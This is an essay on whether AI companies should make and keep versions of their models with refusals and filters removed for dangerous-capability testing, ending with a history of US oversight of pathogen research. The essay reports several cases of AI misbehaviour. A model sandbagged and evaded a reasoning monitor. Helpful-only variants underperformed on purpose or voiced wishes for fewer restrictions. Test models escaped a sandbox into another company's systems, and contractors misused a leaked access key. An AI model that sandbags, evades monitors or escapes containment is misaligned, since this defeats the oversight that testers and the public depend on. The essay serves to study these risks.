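# Governing AI Models Kept Without Safeguards for Dangerous-Capability Tests

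## What a safeguard-stripped model is and who uses one

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or do other serious harm. The public versions refuse many of the requests used in these tests, and filters block others, so companies also test safeguard-stripped variants. A *safeguard-stripped variant* is any version or configuration of a model that runs with some of its protections against misuse removed or reduced. Testing these variants gives a more accurate picture of what the model can do. They would also be more useful than the public product to a thief or a dishonest employee, which raises the question of whether companies should make and keep them at all, and under what rules.

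### How a chat model gets its protections

A chat model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude begins with *pretraining*, in which the developer trains a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The result is a set of numbers, the model's *weights*, which hold whatever the network has learned, including information about virology and software flaws. At this stage the model only continues text. It does not reliably answer questions and has not been trained to refuse them.

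*Post-training* turns this network into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the safety document that a company publishes with a model) says that the aim is a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. It says the methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers shape its later ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the refusal training. xAI first trains the model on worked examples that reason about the refusal policy. It then applies reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests together, so that the model learns to refuse harmful requests without refusing every request that mentions a virus.

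All of this training changes the weights. The other protections are separate programs and procedures around the finished model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several of them. A fast classifier, a small model trained to sort text, checks whether a conversation touches on biology or hacking. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some uses, further classifiers monitor the patterns inside the main model while it writes, and can pause an answer halfway while another check runs. An account with a pattern of suspicious requests may also get an automated review, sometimes a human one, and then restrictions or a ban.

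OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks whether the model itself is acting outside its instructions, for example by deleting data without being asked. The misuse filters have a different purpose, and a company can turn them off for a test while leaving this monitor on.

### Three kinds of variant

Since the protections come in layers, a company can take away one and keep the rest. Three combinations matter most for testing.

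| Variant | Trained to follow instructions | Trained to refuse | Filters around the model | Where the change lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Yes | No | On or off, as the tester chooses | In the weights |
| Refusal-reduced model | Yes | Yes, but less in one field, such as hacking | On or off, as the tester chooses | In the weights or in a setting |
| Classifiers-off configuration | Yes | Yes | Off | In the software around the weights |

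A helpful-only model is a finished assistant, much easier to use than the raw network that pretraining produces. A classifiers-off configuration is the mildest and most routine of the three. OpenAI runs its ordinary safety benchmarks without the outer safeguards to see whether the model's trained behaviour is good enough by itself. It also leaves them off when it tests resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

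The table has no column for monitoring or account checks because they depend on where the model runs. A test on a company's own network has no customer accounts to check. The company decides whether to monitor the run, and OpenAI reports that it now monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools.

Companies do not use these words consistently. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of Astra that OpenAI labels "bio-railfree (helpful-only)". "Bio-railfree" could mean that the model refuses less only in biology, while "helpful-only" could mean that it has no refusal training in any field. The difference matters a lot to someone deciding who may handle the file.

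### Why a refusal hides an ability

*Capability elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do, so that testers don't underestimate it. They write better prompts, supply software tools, allow more time and run the same task repeatedly. Even then, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because further training or longer runs might reveal more capability.

A refusal undoes this work, because a model that declines a question gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests of Astra gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover the practical, rarely published knowledge that someone would need at each stage of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI compares the result with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, a score of 63.33%. It refused or evaded another 16, and when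 OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. Astra therefore scores below or above the expert baseline depending on how OpenAI counts those 16 answers.

OpenAI's correction is deliberately generous, as few models would have got all 16 right. For its own tests, SecureBio instead leaves out the refused questions and scores the rest. Applied to these 60 questions, that method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. It works only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, which is doubtful, because a model with refusal training refuses the dangerous ones. Both methods are guesses about answers the model never gave. Testing a variant that answers the questions removes the need to guess. OpenAI reports scores from such a variant, a helpful-only version, for biology tests at its highest risk level, "Critical", which concerns helping an expert develop a new kind of threat.

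Filters can distort a score in a way that is harder to notice. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that outside evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks when they ran Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long tasks with checkable outcomes. Some science questions set off the biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over in the middle of the task. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the response, so an evaluator who overlooked the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators therefore made two comparisons, one on tasks that Fable 5 had done alone and one that included the mixed results.

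A model without refusal training is still an imperfect test instrument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the sensitive biology tasks. Experts who used that version also found overconfident plans and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and Anthropic thinks such faults may be more pronounced in it than in the normal version. If so, tests of the stripped model could understate the product's danger in some respects and overstate it in others.

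A model can also *sandbag*, or perform below its ability on a test. Testers can see and count refusals, but sandbagging looks like ignorance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it tends to. Still, a helpful-only model that sandbagged would mislead its testers as effectively as a model with all its safeguards.

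### Who runs these versions, and for which tests

Most of the testing happens inside the companies. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. The people who used a helpful-only model in these tests had varied backgrounds. For the biology and chemistry work, Anthropic used panels of biological and chemical defence specialists as well as non-experts, some of whom tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The company's own STEM fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. In an exercise with Frontier Design Group, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to work out how a crop might resist an engineered pathogen. Participants generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot (a copy saved partway through training) with web search and research tools.

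Anthropic also lists *uplift trials* among the tests that refusals tend to spoil. An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model's help. If the model keeps refusing, the results depend more on participants' patience than on how useful the model's help is.

Outside organisations also use these models. Anthropic gives its external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. SecureBio ran its capability tests on two pre-release versions of Astra, including the "railfree" model, with OpenAI's production filters off. It also tested Astra's safeguards, using two configurations that had them in place. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking ability in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems.

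Government institutes also test models. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic names the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as a partner in biology and hacking tests, and the UK AI Security Institute as a tester of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. But an institute's name in a system card is weak evidence that it had a stripped model. The UK institute studied how easily monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, and did at least part of that work through the user interface for developers. xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals, which requires a model that still has them. Contractors may have no access to the model. The consultancy Deloitte helped develop virology tasks for Anthropic, and writing a test doesn't require access to the model being tested.

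How much a stripped variant adds depends on the field. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, says dangerous-capability tests should measure how far a model moves a particular actor towards a particular harm. In biology and chemistry, the model mostly supplies knowledge and advice, which is what refusal training is meant to withhold, so the case for a stripped variant is strongest there. In hacking, the model takes actions itself, and a refusal or a filter can end a long attack halfway, so testers learn little about whether the model could have finished it. Hacking is also the field in which the test itself can do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had left their test environment and broken into another company's systems.

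Tests of autonomy measure whether a model can do long pieces of work alone, particularly AI research. OpenAI's tests include finding bugs in old experiments and speeding up the training of a small model. A safety-trained model has little reason to refuse such ordinary engineering jobs, so testing a stripped version probably adds less than it does in biology. Political manipulation is closer to biology. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign by itself, because the fully trained model refused to try.

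### What companies disclose about the version they tested

A capability score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model produced it. Anthropic describes the versions of Opus 4.6 it tested fairly fully: several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots from which it had removed the harmlessness training, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in hacking or autonomy, so Anthropic counted the scores from every snapshot towards its final assessment. This is a cautious way to judge danger, but it means that a single product leaves behind several stripped models, and that many of the published results come from whichever snapshot scored highest, which may not be the model customers use.

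For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports which version of the model it used for which tests. Several scores on known biological weapons come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered them. The automated tests on novel weapons used the final Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 inconsistently, writing in one place that it "has no safeguards" and in another that it has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1. The second description must be closer to the truth, since Anthropic would hardly have needed a helpful-only snapshot if Mythos 5.1 answered everything.

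The versions of Astra that OpenAI tested varied by risk level. For the lower-level biology tests, which concern help for novices with known threats, it used the ordinary model and published both raw and refusal-adjusted scores. For its new Critical-level tests, it reported results for the ordinary and helpful-only versions side by side, so readers can see how much refusal training affected the results. It is less clear which version took the hacking tests, because OpenAI describes Irregular's test suites and the absence of internet access but calls the model simply "Astra".

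xAI publishes "pre-mitigation" scores for Grok 4.20 in biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation, and explains the phrase as performance before safeguards are in place. It also writes that results come from the final deployed version unless it states otherwise, and it counts refusal training among its safeguards. The scores could therefore belong to a model from before refusal training, or to the finished model without its input filter. xAI never states which, and the two would call for quite different handling.

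There is less evidence about Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight companies' disclosures in a table that covers models from 2025. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, the table lists tests in biology, chemistry, hacking and AI research, along with the human baselines. It mentions helpful-only variants for Anthropic alone, but a summary table can leave things out, so this doesn't prove that Google DeepMind had no stripped variant.

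### A stored copy and a switch

A helpful-only model is a separate set of weights that someone has to store, and it can outlast the tests for which the company made it. When Anthropic audited the behaviour of Opus 4.6, it used a helpful-only version of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to conduct and score the investigations, roughly 2,400 for each model in the comparison. This was presumably because an auditor that plays a malicious user must not refuse the role. A rule to delete every helpful-only model after its own capability tests would have prevented Anthropic from using this one as an auditor.

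A developer can turn off a model's classifiers without keeping a second set of weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and differ in the safeguards around them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the newer pair as one underlying model.

Stored copies and switches therefore need different rules. For a stored copy, a company needs to know how many copies exist, where they are, who can open them and when someone will destroy them. A switch can't be subject to a deletion rule, because the company would have to delete its own product, so the useful rules cover who may turn the filters off, for which accounts and for how long, and whether a log records it. The risk from theft also differs. Because the filters run on the company's servers, anyone who stole the ordinary weights would have an unfiltered model, even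 if the company had never run one, but would still have to get past the refusal training. Someone who stole a helpful-only copy would not.

A model with reduced refusals can be a separate set of weights or a setting on shared weights. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can turn on for risky accounts, which shows that how much a model refuses can be a setting. Readers therefore can't tell from a company's report of "reduced refusals" whether there is a separate weights file to guard.

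Less restricted models for vetted customers differ from helpful-only models kept for testing. Security and biomedical organisations can apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has similar programmes, in which it keeps its monitoring on and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Customers want these models for legitimate work, but testers need to know how a model would handle requests that no customer should make, so even a permissive customer version often cannot replace a helpful-only one. The two roles can overlap, though. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and also ran its automated tests for novel biological weapons on it, so a policy that covered only models built for testing would miss it.

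## Deciding whether to make and keep such a model

A company can measure a new model's dangers by testing the version customers will get, by making and testing a version that answers everything, or by using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous questions. Testing a version that answers everything is usually the most informative, but someone then has to guard that version. Biologists have a similar dispute over whether the knowledge gained from making pathogens more dangerous justifies the risk.

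### What a protected model's score hides

A developer might set a threshold of 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge, above which a model needs stricter protection. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions but refuses half of the test. If it refuses the questions it can and can't answer at the same rate, it scores 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, which is below the threshold. The score measures ability and willingness together. A model that could answer only 40% of the questions and refused none would get the same score, but an attacker who got past the first model's refusals would have a model that could answer twice as many.

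Mixing ability and refusal in one score also makes it hard to compare scores over time. If the developer's next model is no more capable than the first but refuses only a fifth of the questions, it will score 64% and cross the threshold. The developer would see an apparent jump in dangerous ability even though only the refusal rate had changed.

Refusals don't stop everyone. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways around them. Jailbreaks keep working on new models, customers can misuse fine-tuning services, and a thief or an insider may obtain the weights. Testing a model without safeguards gives an estimate of what someone who gets past the refusals would gain.

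### Reporting results from before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI argue that companies should test models both with and without safeguards, and report both results. A *pre-mitigation* evaluation estimates how much harm someone could do if the safeguards failed, and a *post-mitigation* evaluation measures how well the safeguards work. They give different advice for each of the four possible combinations of results.

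| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe behind a company-run interface; the weights need strong protection | No release until the safeguards improve |

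Bowen and colleagues illustrated the scheme with four models that companies have since replaced. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that models almost never refuse them. They then turned some of these into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that an automated filter rated unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, while OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. The two OpenAI models were more able, answering 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude and 45% for Gemini.

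If the danger threshold is 60%, o1 and GPT-4o both count as dangerous. OpenAI could offer o1 through its own interface if it guarded the weights, but GPT-4o would need better safeguards first. If the threshold is 80%, none of the four models counts as dangerous, and GPT-4o's willingness becomes a problem for future models. The classification therefore depends heavily on a threshold that nobody knows how to set, and it is based on only 39 questions. The example also shows that outsiders can make a rough classification without a stripped model, which somewhat weakens the case for making one.

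A developer can argue that a release is safe by showing either that the model lacks the ability to do harm or that its safeguards reliably prevent it. Bowen and colleagues argue for testing both, because evaluations should also guide later decisions. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the same safeguards might work on a dangerous one, and a developer with good safeguards still needs to know how bad a failure would be. The first reason is easy to accept, since testing refusals creates nothing dangerous. The second justifies a model without safeguards only if the result would affect what the developer does.

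They ask companies, at a minimum, to state publicly whether a model has crossed each danger threshold. Where publishing more detail could be a security risk, the company would give its methods and results in confidence to a government body, such as an AI safety institute, which would write a public summary.

### How the gap changes with model size

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a protected model's score can understate its dangerous capabilities. They tested *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The *safety gap* is the difference between what a model will do for an attacker with and without its safeguards.

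They estimated it as in the invented example above, by multiplying a model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons by the share of openly dangerous biology requests that it answered. They did this for five models in Meta's Llama-3 family, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), before and after removing the safeguards.

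Accuracy rose with size, from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But removing them greatly increased compliance: most of the original models agreed to fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the stripped models agreed to as many as 95%. At that upper rate, the combined measure would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. It stayed below 0.05 for the original models at nearly every size, with the exception of the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often to begin with. An evaluator who tested only the original models would therefore have seen almost no increase in danger with size, even though the stripped models became steadily more dangerous.

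Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, but that makes only two families, both now old. The measure is also indirect, because harmless questions stand in for dangerous ones. If a model is worse at the dangerous ones, multiplying the two figures overstates the risk. Still, for a company that publishes its weights, I find no good argument against testing a version without safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can make one, and the company can't apply its own filters to someone else's copy.

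### Anthropic's uplift trials

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which people used a model without its safeguards. A July 2025 comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trial. The company hired groups of 8 to 10 people through outside contractors and gave them up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

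| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk and that 5 or more would indicate significant added risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out serious help to novices, and released Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections. The threshold of 5 was also less cautious than it looks, because with the control group at 25%, even a perfect plan would have produced a ratio of only 4.

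Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) justifies giving trusted people a model without safeguards on the grounds that this measures its maximum capabilities more accurately. But no group in the trial used Claude with its normal safeguards, so the trial measured how much the model helped beyond internet access alone, not how much of that help depended on removing the safeguards.

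In April 2026, Anthropic reported newer trials with a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task that scientists had already published. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. In a separate trial, 10 biologists tried to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview's help. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

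These numbers are uncertain because the groups were small. People using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical mistakes, fewer than those using Opus 4.6. That could be chance, or it could be because the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day over which to spread their 16 hours. Anthropic also labels only the Mythos Preview version "helpful-only". If the Opus 4.6 group's model sometimes refused, some of Mythos Preview's improvement over it might come from the absence of refusals.

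Turning a written plan into a working weapon is also difficult. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic protocols in a real laboratory, and it reports no sign that Claude helped. The group without Claude also did surprisingly well, so the pilot showed little about whether Claude could help. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, partly because the tests may miss important physical obstacles. It still concludes that Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 were largely justified.

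### Theft, insiders and accidents

How much a stolen helpful-only copy adds to the danger depends on what the thief could do with the ordinary weights. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing the safeguards from open models took relatively little computing. If the same is true of a leading company's model, someone skilled enough to steal the ordinary weights would mainly save effort by finding a helpful-only copy beside them. A thief without that skill would gain much more, as would one who found the copy somewhere less secure.

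The second possibility is realistic. Bowen and colleagues warn that theft is a particular concern for organisations that handle several versions of a model or keep pre-mitigation weights for research. They also acknowledge that making a helpful-only version outside the normal training process may create new security risks. They recommend strong security and restricted access, which is sensible, but they discuss these measures only briefly and assume that companies can enforce the restrictions.

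According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors exploited a flaw in 2026 to get an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could reach included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological filters. Nobody took any weights. The article mentions only missing filters, which suggests that the model still had its refusal training. A helpful-only model behind the same key would have lacked that protection too.

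A stripped variant makes the most difference to insiders like these. They can send a model requests but can't change its weights, so its refusals are a real obstacle to them.

Another objection is the risk of accidents, mainly in hacking tests. After test incidents in 2026, Anthropic set requirements for outside partners that run pre-release models without cyber safeguards. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. If that is right, the incidents are a stronger argument for better isolation than for giving up models without safeguards.

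### Whether the variant is a good stand-in

A stripped model is useful for testing only if it has much the same abilities as the original and uses them as fully. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, casts some doubt on both conditions. The researchers examined helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, along with two altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

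Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the most worrying finding for capability tests. The researchers gave each model simple arithmetic problems together with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with its assigned goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5. In its written reasoning, the ordinary model often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only model put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The other four helpful-only models sandbagged less than their ordinary counterparts or about as much. A normal capability test doesn't give the model a reason to fail, so this result doesn't mean that published scores for helpful-only Opus 4.5 are too low. Testers should still check each variant for sandbagging and keep competing goals out of their instructions.

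Most of the five models also ignored an instruction to refuse harmful requests, although they followed other instructions. A company therefore can't rely on telling a helpful-only model what is off limits, and has to enforce restrictions with filters, permissions and isolation. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault, often refusing harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes refused them too.

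Several of the models had wider problems. The altered version of Qwen3-32B sometimes recommended crimes and expressed a wish for world domination. Sonnet 4's problems were milder and rarer, mostly expressing a wish for fewer restrictions to help users better. Most of the models also went along with users' delusions, which is a bad trait in a model meant to judge whether a dangerous plan would work.

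The researchers didn't know how the existing models had been trained, so they trained their own to find the cause of the faults. Models trained only to comply with harmful requests developed many of the same faults, but models trained on a similar amount of harmless material did not. Adding training on a consistent, well-behaved character reduced most of the faults. However, the models still validated delusions, and the version with the most character training sandbagged more. A company can therefore make a better helpful-only model than the simplest method produces, but it has to test the result.

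*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further training. Some further training, even on harmless human-written data, raised the rate to as much as three times that level. Testers who adapt a helpful-only model for a particular test may therefore make it more misaligned without intending to.

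Versions without safeguards, called "helpful-only", don't always score higher than ordinary ones. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, the final ordinary versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 outscored the helpful-only ones. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated tests on both kinds and reported the highest score, much as it had with Opus 4.6. But choosing a different version can't make up for a weak test. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets.

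### Comparing the alternatives

No study compares all the options directly. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and apply to a company that keeps its weights private.

| Option | Accuracy | Cost | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a helpful-only model | High for most misuse tests, with some odd behaviour | Training, plus secure storage for as long as it exists | Highest, and lasts as long as the copy |
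| Make a helpful-only copy for one test, then delete it | The same on the first test; hard to repeat | Training again for each new round | High for a short time |
| Make a field-specific variant | Good in that field if refusals really fall | Training or configuration for each field | High in that field, lower elsewhere |
| Turn off the filters only | Good where the model rarely refuses | Low | Moderate; no extra weights |
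| Use harmless proxy tasks | Fair for knowledge, uncertain for real plans | Low to moderate | Low |
| Run no test | None | None at first | None from testing, but the danger stays unknown |

The obvious first step is to turn off the filters and count the refusals that remain. If there are hardly any, a helpful-only model would add little. The main danger is that people will turn the filters off too widely because it is convenient. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months, and that the setting responsible also turned off the logging.

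A field-specific variant protects less than its name suggests. A biology variant that refuses to write malware would still help someone who wants to work with a pathogen. Removing refusals in one field may also weaken them in others. In the helpful-only study, Qwen models that the researchers had trained in English to comply with harmful requests also refused less in Chinese, including on political topics that the training hadn't covered. This doesn't show that biology training would weaken refusals about hacking, but a company should test for that before calling a variant field-specific.

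Proxy tasks measure knowledge better than one might expect. In the Llama results, accuracy on harmless weapons-related questions hardly changed after the researchers removed the safeguards, so for that kind of test the ordinary model is nearly as informative as the one without safeguards. Proxies can also measure practical skill. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a harmless RNA design task from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, on which 57 people from the American job market had already set a human baseline. The model's average was in the top quarter of the human results. Anthropic treats such skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing a novel weapon. Proxies usually have this limitation, so a poor score is reassuring but a good score doesn't show that the model has the dangerous capability.

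Whether to keep or delete a copy depends largely on what the company will need later. Some comparisons don't require the old model, because saved plans can be regraded. When Deloitte changed its rubric, Anthropic could still report an updated ratio of 1.53 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Other comparisons are much easier to make or repeat while the older variant exists, such as an outside expert's judgment that Opus 4 was about as capable as a helpful-only snapshot of Sonnet 3.7. A company that keeps its test materials and the ordinary weights can usually make another helpful-only copy if a dispute arises, though not necessarily an identical one. The company can set a deletion schedule later, but a planned second use is a better reason to keep a copy than the chance that someone may want it one day.

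Running no test can be defensible if the company assumes the worst about its model. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, and applied strong filters anyway. Once a company has made that decision, testing the same question again on a model without safeguards may not change what it does. Such tests are still useful for questions whose answers could affect a release, such as whether a model can help experts create something new. They can also help show whether the filters are unnecessary, which matters because filters block legitimate research too.

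### When dangerous open models already exist

If anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its refusals, a kept variant may add little to the danger, because a thief would have little reason to steal it. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) makes a related point about Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos 5, arguing that equally capable models such as the open-weight GLM 5.3 already circulate freely. The writer presents this as an opinion, and supporting it would require testing both models without safeguards in the same field.

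A comparison of open and private models has to focus on the particular danger, because general rankings can't show how far apart the models are in that area or whether the gap matters. An open model might match a private one at programming but lag well behind it in virology, perhaps because its developer left dangerous material out of the training data. Even a small gap can matter if it determines whether a plan works.

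The argument is stronger for older models. WDBO, an American broadcaster, quotes an Anthropic report as saying that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. It thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A stolen copy of that version would give those attackers help they don't already have, unless an open model offers the same. Companies most need to test their newest models, which are also the least likely to have an open equivalent.

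Even if an openly available model had exactly the same capabilities, that would address only the objections about theft and misuse. A model that breaks out of a hacking test can damage someone's systems regardless of what other people can download. Open models also weaken the case for testing, because if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a company learns less about the danger its own release would add by measuring that help in one more private model.

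## How research on enhanced pathogens came under review

US rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous developed over about twenty years, mostly in response to particular experiments and accidents. The early disputes were about what scientists should publish. Later rules applied at an earlier stage, when a government agency was deciding whether to fund the work. Since July 2026, federal policy has barred funding for the most dangerous experiments.

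### The Fink report and the NSABB

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that could kill mice vaccinated against the disease. Later that year, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. At the time, no US body was responsible for assessing whether a published experiment might help someone make a biological weapon.

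The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gave the question to a committee led by Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT. In its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, the committee listed seven kinds of experiment that it thought needed review: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, increase its virulence, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon.

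The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves. Universities already had biosafety committees that checked genetic engineering experiments, and the committee proposed that they also review the seven kinds of experiment. It also asked journals to consider the security risks of the papers they published. It proposed a mainly advisory role for the government, and in 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board can review papers and recommend policies, but it cannot approve or stop experiments.

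In 2007, the NSABB proposed defining *dual-use research of concern* (DURC) as legitimate research that could be reasonably anticipated to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misuse to do serious harm. "Reasonably anticipated" became the usual test in later rules. The test is hard to apply because reviewers must predict the result of an experiment that is often proposed because nobody knows the result.

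### The H5N1 ferret experiments

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Two teams wanted to know whether it could come to spread more easily. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

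In December 2011, the NSABB advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. It had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. The members thought that a virus like this could cause a catastrophe if released by accident or on purpose, and that most readers did not need the method. Many influenza researchers disagreed. Laboratories that monitor wild H5N1 would need to know which genetic changes to look for, and nobody had a system for sharing the details with those laboratories alone.

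In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days so that governments could discuss it. The moratorium was voluntary and lasted about a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The NSABB reviewed revised versions at the end of March and voted to change its advice on both papers, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board had heard more about how the results could help surveillance. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

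The board reversed itself partly because it had better information, but it also had few good options. By the time it saw the manuscripts, both viruses existed, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. Redaction might have slowed someone who wanted to copy the work, but it could not reduce the risk of an accident in the laboratories that held the viruses.

### Lists of agents and experiments

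The government issued its first DURC policy on March 29, 2012, while the NSABB was meeting about the revised papers. It told federal agencies to search the research they funded for projects that involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu. A project on the list needed closer review if reviewers could reasonably expect it to have at least one of seven effects:

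- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The seven effects resemble the Fink committee's list. As new policies replaced old ones, the effects appeared again, with small changes, in the rules of 2017, 2025 and 2026.

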